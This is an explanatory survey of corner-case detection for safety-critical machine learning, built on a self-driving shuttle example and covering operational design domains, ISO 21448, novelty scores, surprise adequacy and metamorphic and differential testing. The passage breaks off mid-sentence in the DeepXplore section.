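# Corner-case detection for machine-learning systems: finding where a model fails within its operational design domain

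## What a corner case is and where it lies in the operational design domain

In machine learning, a corner case is an input or situation that a learned system is meant to handle but may handle wrongly. Corner-case detection means finding such cases, before the system goes into service or while it is running. Most of the research concerns automated driving, with less on aircraft, railways and medical imaging.

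In an invented example, a small self-driving shuttle bus follows a fixed route around a town. Its camera feeds a pedestrian detector, a program that draws a box around each person in the image, and the bus brakes for anyone in its path. Engineers test the detector on 10,000 pedestrians, and it finds 9,900 of them, or 99%. But 100 of the 10,000 wear dark clothing at dusk in rain, and the detector misses 40 of those, while finding 99.4% of everyone else. The overall score barely reflects this problem, since fixing it completely would raise the score by only 0.4 points. In autumn, the evening rush falls at dusk, and the dark-clothed group grows from 1% of pedestrians to 5%. Without any change to the detector, the share of pedestrians it misses rises from 1% to about 2.6%.

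The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists several causes of such weak spots. Low light and rain make images ambiguous, especially for distant objects. The training data may have gaps. Learning methods also tend to lower the overall error rate by trading accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. They can also rely on accidental patterns in the data, as when one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Annotators also make mistakes. The shuttle's detector could be affected by all of these at once, and the engineers could not identify the causes from its test score.

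The *model* is the learned part of the system, a mathematical function whose internal numbers a training program has adjusted to fit examples. Those examples are the *training data*, which here are street pictures with hand-drawn boxes around the pedestrians. The engineers hold back other examples, the *test data*, to measure how well the model does. An *error* is an output that differs from the right answer, such as a missed pedestrian or a box around a lamp post.

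Testers use the term *test oracle* for whatever determines the right answer. It may be a human label, a rule or a comparison with another system. For ordinary software, the oracle is often a written specification. The National Academies point out that for a learned component, the training examples take the specification's place. Nobody has written down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, which is much of the reason for training a model. A tester who produces a new picture therefore needs a person, or some substitute, to label it.

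### The operational design domain

The *operational design domain* (the domain, for short) sets out where the system is supposed to work. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines it as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". These conditions can concern place, time, environment or the vehicle itself, such as its speed and what its sensors can perceive. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified", so the domain is a declaration by the manufacturer and can include conditions in which the system works badly.

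Suppose the shuttle's domain covers its route at up to 25 km/h, from sunrise to the end of dusk, in dry weather or rain. This excludes night and snow but includes rain at dusk, so missing a pedestrian in those conditions is a failure within the domain. The operator could narrow the domain by suspending the service at dusk whenever it rains. ISO lists functional restrictions among the permissible remedies, but this one would leave passengers without a shuttle at those times.

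Other industries have adopted the operational design domain. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, gives an unusually compact example, a model that looks for welding defects in images. Experts set limits on brightness and allowed the part to be rotated between −30 and +30 degrees and shifted by up to 5 millimetres. Three quantities are not enough to describe a street, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that no one can list every conceivable driving situation. How engineers write a domain down is a problem in its own right.

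Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that some engineers define the domain for the whole system, in terms such as weather and speed, while others define it for the model's input, in terms such as brightness and contrast. The two boundaries may not match, because drizzle on a dirty lens can give the shuttle a worse picture than a downpour on a clean one.

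### Two meanings of "corner case"

The term "corner case" is older than machine learning. Engineers use *edge case* for a situation where one parameter is at its extreme, and *corner case* for one where several are at their extremes together or, more loosely, for any unusual combination of conditions. Geometrically, if each of *n* parameters has a minimum and a maximum, the permitted values fill an *n*-dimensional box with 2^*n* corners, so ten parameters give 1,024 corners. In the shuttle's domain, the dimmest light alone is an edge case, while the dimmest light combined with the heaviest rain and the darkest coat is a corner case, even though each of the three is within its permitted range.

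Machine-learning researchers use the term "corner case" in two ways. According to *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks by Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), some keep close to the old meaning and use it for rare combinations of input values. Others use it for wrong behaviour, such as a detector's failure to find relevant objects at relevant places. Houben and colleagues prefer the second usage and define corner cases as "inputs that result in unexpected or incorrect behaviour of the AI function". They accept that rare inputs may well be difficult, but do not make rarity part of the definition.

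If corner cases are defined by rarity, engineers can list them from the domain before anyone has trained a model, and the list stays valid when they replace the model. Corner cases defined by error are specific to a particular model, so retraining the detector may fix some and create others. Houben and colleagues observe that some corner cases are specific to a network's type or layout, which makes findings hard to apply to other networks, and that the space to search grows very large once hardware, architecture and training data all matter.

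The wet evening satisfies both definitions, which makes it a convenient example and a slightly misleading one. Plenty of cases satisfy only one.

### A map of the domain

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, depict the model and its domain as nested regions. The outermost region is the world, which includes everything the system could meet. The domain lies within it and contains a smaller region that the model represents, roughly the conditions that the training data cover well. The data miss the rest of the domain. The model also errs in places within the covered region, because of its structure or training.

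Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign falls outside the domain. A rare sign that appears in only a few training pictures falls in the margin. A sign falls into a hole if the model never learned it because the engineers tuned the training for the best overall score. For a vehicle meant to drive anywhere ("level 5" on the industry's automation scale), the domain is the whole world, so the designers must account for the Chinese sign too.

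Whether the shuttle's wet-evening case is in the margin or in a hole depends on the data. If the engineers collected three pictures of dark-clothed people in rain at dusk, the case is in the margin, and more pictures may fix it. If they collected five thousand and the detector still misses four people in ten, the case is in a hole, and they probably need a different model or a better camera. Either way, it is a *failure region*, a connected or describable part of the domain where the model errs much more often than elsewhere.

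The *training distribution* is the pattern of inputs and labels from which the training data came, and an *out-of-distribution* input is one unlike those data. Hodge and colleagues apply the second term broadly, to the holes as well as the margin. Dario and colleagues reserve it for inputs that differ from the training data, and use "out of model scope" for inputs on which a given model does not perform acceptably. The narrower usage seems better because it leaves open whether unusual inputs are the ones on which a model fails, a question that a term covering every error would settle by definition.

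In this usage, "outside the domain", "outside the training data" and "wrong" are three separate properties, and all eight combinations can occur. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution wholly inside the domain because engineers generally collect data to represent a domain they have already specified, but they say that this is a choice and that in theory neither has to contain the other. Suppose the shuttle's engineers added night-time pictures from an earlier project to their training set. The table below shows the combinations in that case.

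| Inside the domain? | Like the training data? | Detector right? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A pedestrian in a light coat at noon |
| Yes | Yes | No | A pedestrian half hidden by the bus-stop sign at noon, a common sight in the training pictures |
| Yes | No | Yes | A pedestrian in a carnival costume |
| Yes | No | No | A dark-clothed pedestrian at dusk in rain, where the training set has almost no such pictures |
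| No | Yes | Yes | A pedestrian under a street lamp at night |
| No | Yes | No | A pedestrian away from the lamps at night |
| No | No | Yes | A pedestrian in light snow |
| No | No | No | A pedestrian in a blizzard |

The designers are responsible for the model's failures on the pedestrian behind the bus-stop sign and the one in dark clothes. An alarm for unfamiliar images would catch the dark clothes but miss the bus-stop sign, and it would go off needlessly for the carnival costume. Dario and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Guerin and others, call unfamiliarity at best a rough proxy for error.

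Unfamiliar things can appear even in a carefully defined domain. Many applications are what the National Academies call open worlds, where new kinds of object, vehicle or disease appear while the system is well within its domain. For example, somebody will eventually cross the shuttle's route on a device that did not exist when the engineers took their pictures.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

For road vehicles, the older ISO 26262 series deals with faults such as failed hardware and software bugs. ISO 21448 deals with systems that have no such fault but are still dangerous because their specification or performance is inadequate. ISO calls the absence of unreasonable risk from these inadequacies the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), and says the issue is particularly relevant to machine learning. The shuttle's detector falls under ISO 21448, since every part of it works as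 built.

The standard also describes a causal chain in which a *triggering condition* in the surroundings activates an insufficiency in the system, which may lead to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes unnecessarily. For the shuttle, the triggering condition is the dark coat in the rain at dusk, the insufficiency is the detector's poor accuracy in those conditions, and the hazardous behaviour is that the shuttle drives on.

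ISO then sorts scenarios, meaning sequences of scenes over time, by whether engineers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. That gives four areas:

- known and not hazardous: the light coat at noon, which the engineers have tested many times;
- known and hazardous: the wet evening, once a test has exposed it;
- unknown and hazardous: the same wet evening before anyone looked;
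- unknown and not hazardous: the carnival costume that nobody thought of and the bus handles well.

Once engineers know about a hazard, they can change the function, restrict it, or assess the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that the standard requires an explicit evaluation of risk for known scenarios, whereas for unknown ones the manufacturer has to show by statistical testing that the risk is low enough. Testing therefore aims to shrink the unknown hazardous area. Each discovery moves a scenario from unknown to known, and a repair can then make it harmless.

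Shrinking a hazardous area does not necessarily reduce risk in proportion. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, while risk depends on how often those scenarios occur and how much harm they do. A thousand scenarios that each occur once a century may matter less than one that occurs every week, such as a wet evening. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, reports that the SOTIF standard provides no metric for the size of the hazardous set but suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

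A hazardous scenario also differs from a model error. The detector may miss a pedestrian in one frame but find her in the next, leaving the bus ample time to brake, so the error creates no hazard. A hazard can also arise when the detector finds everyone but the planning software brakes too late. Counts of errors and hazardous scenarios can therefore be very different for the same bus.

### Searching beforehand and warning at run time

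"Corner-case detection" can mean searching for failures before deployment or warning of them at run time. Before deployment, engineers have time, labels and the freedom to rerun tests. They produce a list of failures, a description of a failure region or an estimated failure rate, and use it to repair the system or restrict its domain. At run time, a monitor on a moving bus has to assess a single image, without a label, in a fraction of a second. It can only raise an alarm so that the bus slows down or a person takes over.

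Dario and colleagues divide such monitors into three kinds, according to whether they check that conditions are inside the domain, that the input resembles the training data, or that the model's internal states and outputs look normal. The National Academies warn that a domain monitor that relies on a learned model to recognise fog will inherit that model's errors. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) avoids learned monitors, arguing that a neural network monitoring the boundary of a domain would itself need a domain and a safety case. Engineers can test novelty monitors only on novelties they already know of, and the National Academies say that nobody can check before deployment whether those resemble the ones the system will encounter.

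Finding corner cases in recorded data and detecting them on the road use many of the same techniques. A score for how unusual an image looks can sort a year of recordings overnight or trigger an alarm while the vehicle is driving. The two tasks also support each other. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to define, before release, a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, and an emergency stop that a vehicle records in service can become a test case for the next version.

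Researchers disagree about what to look for, and there are broadly five views. The first is that corner cases are inputs missing from the training data, so testers should measure how far a new image lies from the training images. The second is that they are errors, which testers should search for directly, by darkening an image until the detector misses the pedestrian or by steering a simulated pedestrian until the bus hits him. In the third view, held by engineers who start from the domain, corner cases are rare combinations of operating conditions, and these engineers try to cover the combinations of light, rain and clothing systematically. Researchers who take a fourth approach collect inputs on which the model fails and look for groups that share a describable property, such as dark coats on wet roads. The last view is that only an estimate of a model's failure rate over the whole domain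 can show whether it works, and that no collection of cases is large enough to replace that estimate.

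## The view that corner cases are inputs missing from the training data

Training fits a model's outputs to the examples and constrains its outputs on other inputs only indirectly. If the shuttle's training set contains almost no dark-clothed pedestrians on wet evenings, the detector may still find such people because they look enough like other pedestrians, but nobody has good grounds for expecting it to. Researchers who hold the first view therefore look for corner cases where the training data are sparse or absent. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, state the underlying assumption that networks are likely to make more errors on unfamiliar inputs.

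The view is very attractive in practice because a program can measure how unfamiliar a new picture is using only the picture, the model and the training data, whereas a search for errors needs a test oracle for every new picture. The shuttle's operator would need to send only the thousand most unfamiliar frames to the annotators.

Nobody has to think of the corner cases in advance, either. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) points out that there are infinitely many, and that a detector trained on examples of them may find only similar ones. For most kinds of corner case, it recommends training on normal driving alone, so that the detector flags whatever deviates from it.

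### Predicting the next frame

Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, wanted a corner-case score for video from a moving car, since earlier methods had assumed a fixed camera, mostly for surveillance. They define a corner case as an object of a relevant class, in a relevant place, that the driving system cannot predict. This excludes an aircraft that suddenly enters the top of the picture, which is unpredictable but rarely matters for driving, and a pedestrian who behaves erratically a long way off. They also exclude dangerous events that the system can predict, reasoning that it will then react properly. That seems optimistic, since the planning software can still brake too late.

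The method computes a score for each frame:

1. One network assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes. Eight of these, including person, rider, car and bicycle, can move, and only they count as relevant.
2. A second network looks at the preceding frames and predicts the current one.
3. The program subtracts the real frame from the prediction, which gives an error *e* for each pixel. Predictions tend to be poor in finely detailed areas, so it blurs both frames first.
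4. It sets the error to zero wherever the pixel belongs to an irrelevant class, such as road or vegetation.
5. It squares the remaining errors, multiplies each by a weight for its position, and adds them up: score = Σ *e*² × (1 − *h*/(*H* − 1)). Here *h* is the pixel's row, counted from zero at the bottom, and *H* is the number of rows.
6. It rescales the scores so that the lowest in the recording becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The user then chooses a threshold.

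The weight falls from 1 in the bottom row to 0 in the top row, on the assumption that things lower in the picture are closer. Bolte and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and expect a real system to measure distance with a laser scanner (lidar). In a picture five rows high, an error of 10 grey levels on a pedestrian contributes 10² × 0.75 = 75 in the second row from the bottom and 25 in the fourth. The same error on a swaying tree contributes nothing.

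They tried the method on demonstration videos from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities. In the video they describe, the highest score came when a woman suddenly crossed the road at a bend. An overtaking manoeuvre and a nearby oncoming car also stood out. This is encouraging but only an illustration, because they knew of no driving data with labelled corner cases, so they could not count false alarms or misses.

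The oncoming car shows a difficulty with the method. Meeting another car is ordinary, but the prediction network was trained on only two videos, so it could fail to predict ordinary things. Bolte and colleagues distinguish a *novelty*, which is anything missing from the training data, from an *anomaly*, which is a departure from normal behaviour. The two coincide when there is enough varied training data, but otherwise many novelties are harmless.

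Steps 4 and 6 also cause problems. The first network has to assign unknown objects to one of its 19 classes, as Bolte and colleagues acknowledge. If it mistakes the dark-clothed pedestrian for road, step 4 deletes the errors she causes and she adds nothing to the score. The method therefore depends on the kind of perception it is supposed to check. Because step 6 rescales the scores, the most unusual frame of any recording scores 1, even if nothing out of the ordinary happened on the drive.

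### Five levels of corner case

Breitenstein and colleagues adopt Bolte's definition and sort corner cases into five levels, which they order by how hard they expect detection to be. The table starts with the easiest level and draws on their examples.

| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Pixel values, across much of the image or in a small part | The setting sun blinds the camera; a leaf lands on the windscreen |
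| Domain | The general appearance of the surroundings | A car from continental Europe reaches Britain, where everyone drives on the left |
| Object | A kind of object absent from the training data | A bear stands in a residential street |
| Scene | Known objects in unusual numbers or places | A demonstration fills the street; a fallen tree blocks it |
| Scenario | A pattern over several frames, which may be risky but known, new but harmless, or new and dangerous | The car overtakes a cyclist; it meets its first railway crossing, with the gates open; a person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

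Breitenstein and colleagues use the levels to match methods to problems. Engineers can simulate dead pixels, so they can train a network to recognise them from labelled examples. For unknown objects, the researchers suggest measuring the model's uncertainty at each pixel. A program could detect an unusual crowd by counting people and applying a threshold. For scenarios, they favour frame prediction of the kind Bolte and colleagues used. For a change of surroundings, Breitenstein and colleagues warn that a detector trained with pictures from one foreign domain may do worse on another.

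Other researchers have extended the scheme. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021) adds radar and lidar, along with a "method layer" for cases that arise from uncertainty in the learning method or the data distribution. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) divides the pixel level into hardware problems, such as a broken lens, and physical ones, such as dirt on an intact lens.

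The levels give test teams specific scenes to film, and Breitenstein and colleagues describe their longer list of examples as almost a set of stage directions. The levels work less well as a definition because they rely on a person's idea of normal traffic. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object that earlier work treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, even though the existing "level 3" systems from BMW and Daimler, which drive themselves under limited conditions, operate only in traffic jams. An empty motorway might be unusual for a model trained on jams.

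### Corner cases as low probability

Schmidt and colleagues therefore define corner cases relative to a particular training set. Let *P* be the distribution of images and labels in that set. A new image *x* with correct label *y* is a corner case if and only if *P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0. This definition does not depend on whether a person would find the image difficult.

They distinguish two types, according to which part of the pair is missing from the data:

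- In a *semantic* corner case, the image as a whole looks familiar but part of it shows something new. Formally, *P*(*y*) ≈ 0 and the probability of the affected part of the image is also near zero, while the probability of the whole image is positive.
- In a *covariate* corner case, the contents are familiar but the image as a whole is not, so *P*(*x*) ≈ 0 while *P*(*y*) > 0.

Cityscapes has no aeroplanes and no bad weather. For a model trained on it, an aeroplane on the road would be a semantic corner case, and a familiar street in fog would be a covariate one. An aeroplane in fog would be both. The wet evening is a covariate case for the shuttle, since its training set contains plenty of pedestrians but almost none who look like this.

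Most of the five levels fit this division. Pixel and domain cases are covariate, and object cases are semantic. Scene cases are harder to classify because they involve familiar things in unfamiliar places. Schmidt and colleagues remark that a tree in the road, for example, is like an unknown object to a model that uses location, but is not a corner case for a model that ignores location.

The definition cannot be used directly as a test. A camera almost never takes exactly the same picture twice, so if *P* only counts exact matches among the training images, almost every new picture has probability zero. A practical detector has to estimate how many training images are similar to the new one, which requires deciding what makes two images similar.

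For covariate cases, Schmidt and colleagues compute this similarity from the model's own features. The first half of an image network, the *encoder*, turns an image into a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly a learned feature appears at each position. The detector averages each channel over all positions to get one number per channel, and stores the resulting list for every training image. For a new image, it computes the list *z* and finds the 50th-nearest stored list, *z*₅₀. The score is −‖*z* − *z*₅₀‖², the negative squared distance between them. An image that scores below a chosen threshold counts as out of distribution.

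Suppose there are only two channels. The wet evening has the averages (0.9, 0.1) and its 50th-nearest neighbour has (0.3, 0.5), so the score is −(0.36 + 0.16) = −0.52. A picture taken at noon has many close neighbours. If its 50th-nearest neighbour is at a distance of 0.1, it scores −0.01. A threshold of −0.1 would separate the two pictures. Schmidt and colleagues also try a *Gaussian mixture*, which represents the stored lists as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and use its density at *z* as the score.

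Averaging works for fog or darkness, which affect the whole picture, but a single pedestrian occupies few positions and barely changes the averages. The shuttle's alarm would therefore respond to the dusk and the rain but hardly to the coat, and it would probably also go off on an empty wet street.

For semantic cases, the framework uses existing networks that output an uncertainty for each pixel. Such a network gives each of *K* classes a positive number that grows with the evidence for that class, and the uncertainty is *K* divided by the sum of these numbers. With three classes, the values 98, 1 and 1 give 3/100 = 0.03, while 1, 1 and 1 give 3/3 = 1. The detector can then group neighbouring uncertain pixels into an unknown object. In Schmidt and colleagues' tests, the covariate detector separated most other driving datasets from Cityscapes almost perfectly but did much worse on light fog,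 which also degraded the models' performance less.

### Surprise adequacy

Kim and colleagues also compare new inputs with the training data inside the network, but they take the model's own answer into account. They record how strongly each chosen neuron responds to an input. The resulting list of numbers is the input's *activation trace*. Their *distance-based surprise adequacy* (DSA) then relates the trace to the boundary between classes:

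DSA(*x*) = distance(*x*, *r*) / distance(*r*, *s*)

Here *r* is the training input whose trace is closest to that of *x*, among those the model puts in the same class as *x*. *s* is the training input closest to *r*, among those the model puts in a different class. All distances are between traces. The formula uses predicted classes, so *x* needs no label.

A small classifier labels cut-outs from the shuttle's pictures as "pedestrian" or "lamp post". Each trace consists of the activations of two of its neurons. The wet-evening pedestrian has the trace (5, 5), and the model classifies her correctly. The nearest training pedestrian, *r*, is at (2, 1), a distance of 5, and the lamp post nearest to *r* is at (2, 11), a distance of 10 from *r*. Her DSA is therefore 5/10 = 0.5. A noon pedestrian at (2, 2) is 1 away from *r*, so his DSA is 1/10 = 0.1.

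The division makes the score relative to the gap between classes, since a distance of 5 matters more if lamp posts are close by. It also limits the method to classifiers, because a network that outputs a steering angle has no class boundaries. For such models, Kim and colleagues offer a likelihood-based version, which estimates the density of training traces around the new one and takes the negative logarithm, so traces in sparse regions get high scores.

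They tested both versions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The models were less accurate on the more surprising test images, as the assumption implies. Results were more mixed on *adversarial examples*, images with tiny changes that make a model err. For one type of attack on the digit model, the likelihood-based version ranked the altered images as less surprising than the untouched ones when it used the last hidden layer, but it detected the attack almost perfectly when it used an earlier layer.

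The engineer's choice of layer therefore matters a great deal. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, identify this as a known weakness and show that results also vary with the randomness of training. When they trained the same digit model 100 times, changing only the random elements, the AUC of the likelihood-based version on adversarial images ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. (The AUC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen altered image above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The distance-based version varied less, and its AUC averaged 0.97 on adversarial images but only 0.84 on images with realistic corruptions such as changed contrast, which are closer to what the shuttle would meet.

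The program also needs a lot of computation, because it compares each test input with the whole training set. Weiss and colleagues found that using a random third of the training data gave almost the same results on MNIST, but they caution that MNIST is small and clean.

Surprise has no upper limit, and a very surprising input may be irrelevant. Kim and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs. They want test sets to cover a range of surprise up to a chosen maximum. That maximum is not based on the operational design domain, so someone still has to remove inputs that fall outside the domain, such as pedestrians in blizzards when the domain excludes blizzards.

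Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, adapt DSA to look for errors. They define a corner case as an input that the model gets wrong, or would get wrong after a small change, so they hold the second view but use the first view's measure. They also found that one rare training example can make DSA rate a similar rare input as ordinary. If the shuttle's training set contains a single wet-evening pedestrian, with the trace (5, 5.1), that picture becomes the new *r* for the next wet-evening pedestrian. It is only 0.1 away, so the next pedestrian's DSA drops from 0.5 to about 0.02.

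Their first change replaces the denominator with the distance from *x* to the nearest input of another class. In the original example this is about 6.7, so the score rises from 0.5 to 0.75. They then replace the single neighbours with averages, first over a whole class and finally over a small neighbourhood, of 20 inputs in their tests. This last version did best overall. Using the final layer of a digit model, it raised the AUC for finding misclassified images from 0.976 to 0.997. On photographs of metal castings, where the model had to spot defective parts, the AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.99. However, the casting result is based on only about 15 mistakes, because the model was right on 97.9% of the 715 test images.

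### Errors that remain after training

Schmidt and colleagues define corner cases so that an input stops being one once it joins the training set, whether or not the model then gets it right. They acknowledge that added data are "no longer a CC" and that weather conditions stop counting as corner cases once they are included in training. They conclude that engineers can resolve corner cases by adding selected examples or by altering existing images to imitate expected disturbances.

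Restricting the definition to missing data is defensible because more data is the obvious remedy only for cases in the margin of the domain. The definition includes those cases and leaves out the holes.

Even so, "resolve" is too strong. With five thousand such pictures in the training set, the wet evening would no longer count as a corner case, even if the bus's detector still missed people. Under a definition based on the model's error, it would remain a corner case until the detector improved.

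How quickly a case stops being flagged depends on the corner-case detector. Adding one image hardly changes the distance to the 50th-nearest neighbour, so Schmidt and colleagues' method would continue to flag wet evenings until the training set held roughly fifty similar images. With the original DSA, one similar image can be enough. Both numbers are unrelated to how many examples the pedestrian detector needs to learn to detect the pedestrian.

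### Known dangers

A child running out from behind a parked car is perhaps the most familiar corner case in driving, and a large training set may well contain it. The "risky" scenarios of Breitenstein and colleagues, such as overtaking a cyclist, are known by definition. It is hard to see how either can qualify if corner cases are inputs missing from the training data.

Schmidt and colleagues reply that such situations are difficult because of how the vehicle has to behave, not because its perception lacks data. They call these "observability" corner cases. The current image lacks the necessary information, so the system has to infer it from earlier frames or from prior knowledge, such as their rule "drive slowly near parked cars, since children can appear". Their method assesses one image at a time, and they leave these cases to future work.

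The reply is right about the image, because even a perfect pedestrian detector has nothing to find before the child appears, and more pictures of children would not help. But the reply sets aside one of the most important older examples, which narrows the claim that the new definition can describe them all. The parked car is still inside the shuttle's domain and still dangerous, and the operator would have to learn about it from something other than a novelty score.

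Bolte and colleagues' method does better here in one respect. Its score would probably jump when the child came into view, because the prediction network would not have predicted a person there. This would help an engineer searching recordings for near misses, but it would come too late on the road, where the bus should already have slowed down by then.

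## The view that corner cases are errors, found by altering inputs

Researchers who hold the second view look directly for wrong outputs, because a pedestrian whom the detector misses is in danger whether or not the training set contains similar pictures. They start with real inputs, since random pixels would mostly give pictures that no camera will take, and change them until the model errs. For example, an engineer working on the shuttle might take a picture of a pedestrian at noon, darken it, add rain and recolour her coat. If the detector misses her after any of these changes, the engineer has found an error to repair.

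Ordinary testing finds such errors slowly. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) argue in *DeepXplore* that testing on a random split of one collection of pictures may exercise only a small part of what the network has learned, and that people have to label every picture. They mention a Tesla crash in which the car's software failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky, a case they say the company's tests did not include. A tester who can brighten the sky in an existing picture can create similar cases without waiting for them to occur.

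### Weighting errors by relevance

A detector on a busy street makes many small errors, most of them without consequences. Heidecker and colleagues (2023) therefore define a corner case by how wrong the model's answer is likely to be and how much that matters for the task. A *loss* function sets a penalty for giving the answer *ŷ* when the truth is *y*, for example 0 if they match and 1 if they do not. A weight *w* expresses relevance, and may depend on the input *x*, the truth *y* and the context *c* of the task. An input is a corner case if

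E[*w*(*x*, *y*, *c*) × loss(*ŷ*, *y*)] > *τ*

Here E is the average over the possible truths for this input, weighted by their probabilities, *ŷ* is the answer with the smallest expected loss, and *τ* is a threshold the engineer chooses.

Suppose the shuttle's classifier gives a dim shape a 0.6 probability of being a pedestrian and a 0.4 probability of being a lamp post. Answering "pedestrian" gives the lower expected loss, 0.4. If shapes near the shuttle have a weight of 10 and distant ones a weight of 1, the weighted loss is 4 for a near shape and 0.4 for a distant one. With a threshold of 1, only the near shape is a corner case.

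Besides filtering out distant pedestrians, the weight largely determines which points count as corner cases. Heidecker and colleagues illustrate their definition with an artificial two-class problem, where the expected loss is high all along the boundary between the classes. They regard many of the points there as ordinary, and they want to keep some relevant points further away whose loss is low. They use the weight to make that selection. They suggest factors for setting it, such as distance and type of object, but give no general method, so two teams with the same detector could draw up quite different lists. That seems acceptable, because somebody has to decide that a near pedestrian matters more than a distant one, and the formula at least makes that decision visible to others.

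If dusk and rain leave so little detail in a picture that a person and a lamp post look alike, even the best possible classifier has an expected loss near 0.5, and more training pictures will not reduce it. Heidecker and colleagues also describe corner cases in words, as relevant cases that should improve the model if the training set contained more of them. The ambiguous picture does not fit that description, yet its loss can easily exceed the threshold in the formula. Whether it should count as a corner case depends on the purpose. The bus ought to slow down for a shape that may be a person, but an engineer choosing pictures for the next round of training would waste money on it.

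The formula also needs probabilities that nobody knows for a new picture, so in practice the model has to estimate them. If the classifier assigns a 99% probability to the woman in the dark coat being a lamp post, the expected loss is 0.01, or 0.1 with the weight of 10, which is too low for the picture to count as a corner case. Heidecker and colleagues recommend *calibration*, which adjusts a model's confidence until it matches how often the model is right, but they warn that this stops working if the data change after deployment. A tester can find a confident error only by comparing the output with something outside the model.

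### Rules for how the output should change

When an engineer darkens a picture to test a model, the new picture has no label. A *metamorphic relation*, a rule for how the output should respond to a known change in the input, can replace the label. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the general form *p*(*f*(*i*)) = *g*(*p*(*i*)), where *p* is the program, *f* changes the input *i*, and *g* is the matching change in the output. For example, a tester can check that a sine program satisfies sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*) at *x* = 0.7 without knowing the sine of 0.7.

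Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied the idea to networks that steer a car from camera images. Their rule is that the steering angle should hardly change when the weather or the light does. They tested three networks, called Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition run by the online school Udacity. To alter the pictures, they used nine transformations:

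- adding a constant to every pixel (brightness) or multiplying by one (contrast);
- shifting, scaling, shearing or rotating the picture;
- blurring it;
- adding fog or rain with filters from Adobe Photoshop.

Requiring identical angles would raise too many false alarms, since a driver can steer slightly differently and still be safe. Tian and colleagues therefore tolerate an error in proportion to the network's usual one:

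(*θ̂* − *θ*ₜ)² ≤ *λ* × MSE

Here *θ̂* is the human driver's steering angle for the original picture, *θ*ₜ is the network's angle for the altered one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures. The original pictures still need labels, but each label works for any number of altered versions. Checking against the human's angle has an advantage over comparing the network's two outputs with each other, because a network that steers wrongly both before and after rain is added would pass that comparison.

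For most of their results, Tian and colleagues set *λ* to 5, which is quite lenient. Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06, so this setting allowed it to be off by √(5 × 0.06), or about 0.55. If the errors are on the same scale as the predictions, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, 0.55 is nearly 14 degrees.

Even so, they counted 6,339 errors. The number depends heavily on *λ*, with rain producing 6,133 errors at *λ* = 1, 741 at *λ* = 5 and 63 at *λ* = 10. Almost two thirds of the 6,339 errors (4,112) came from one network, Rambo, in fog. An engineer would probably treat these as one weakness and Chauffeur's 650 errors in rain as another. After Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with some of the foggy and rainy pictures, its mean squared error on the remaining foggy ones fell from 0.18 to 0.10, and it remained as accurate on the originals.

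### When the alteration changes the right answer

The relation works only if the right answer stays the same. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that it may change when they rotate a picture by 30 degrees, because the road then points in a different direction. Their false alarms included a picture they had shifted by 50 pixels in each direction.

For the simple transformations, they therefore kept only the settings where the network's mean squared error stayed close to its value on the original pictures. This removes the large rotations but can also remove real failures. Suppose a network steers badly in every picture above a certain contrast. Its average error at those settings is high, so the filter discards them as if the contrast had changed the right answer. The method is circular because it uses the performance of the network under test to determine whether the right answer changed.

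Tian and colleagues did not filter images with added fog or rain, which they assumed do not change the correct steering angle. They inspected the reported errors and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. This low rate is reassuring, although they call the inspection subjective and had no independent judges.

For the shuttle, the engineers can choose relations that are easier to defend. The box around a pedestrian should not move when her coat changes from beige to black. But if the engineers add so much fog that no person could find her in the picture, the detector can't match the old label, and a miss shows only that the fog was too thick. The relation needs a limit on the fog, preferably the one in the operational design domain.

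### Comparing several models

Pei and colleagues' program, DeepXplore, needs no labels. It runs several networks that do the same job, and if they disagree about an input, at least one must be wrong. Software engineers call this *differential testing* and have long used it on compilers and similar programs.

The search starts from a picture *x* that all the networks assign to the same class *c*. The program picks one network *j* at random and tries to change the picture so that *j* abandons class *c* while the others keep it. At the same time, it tries to activate a neuron *n* that no test has activated so far. It does this by raising the value of

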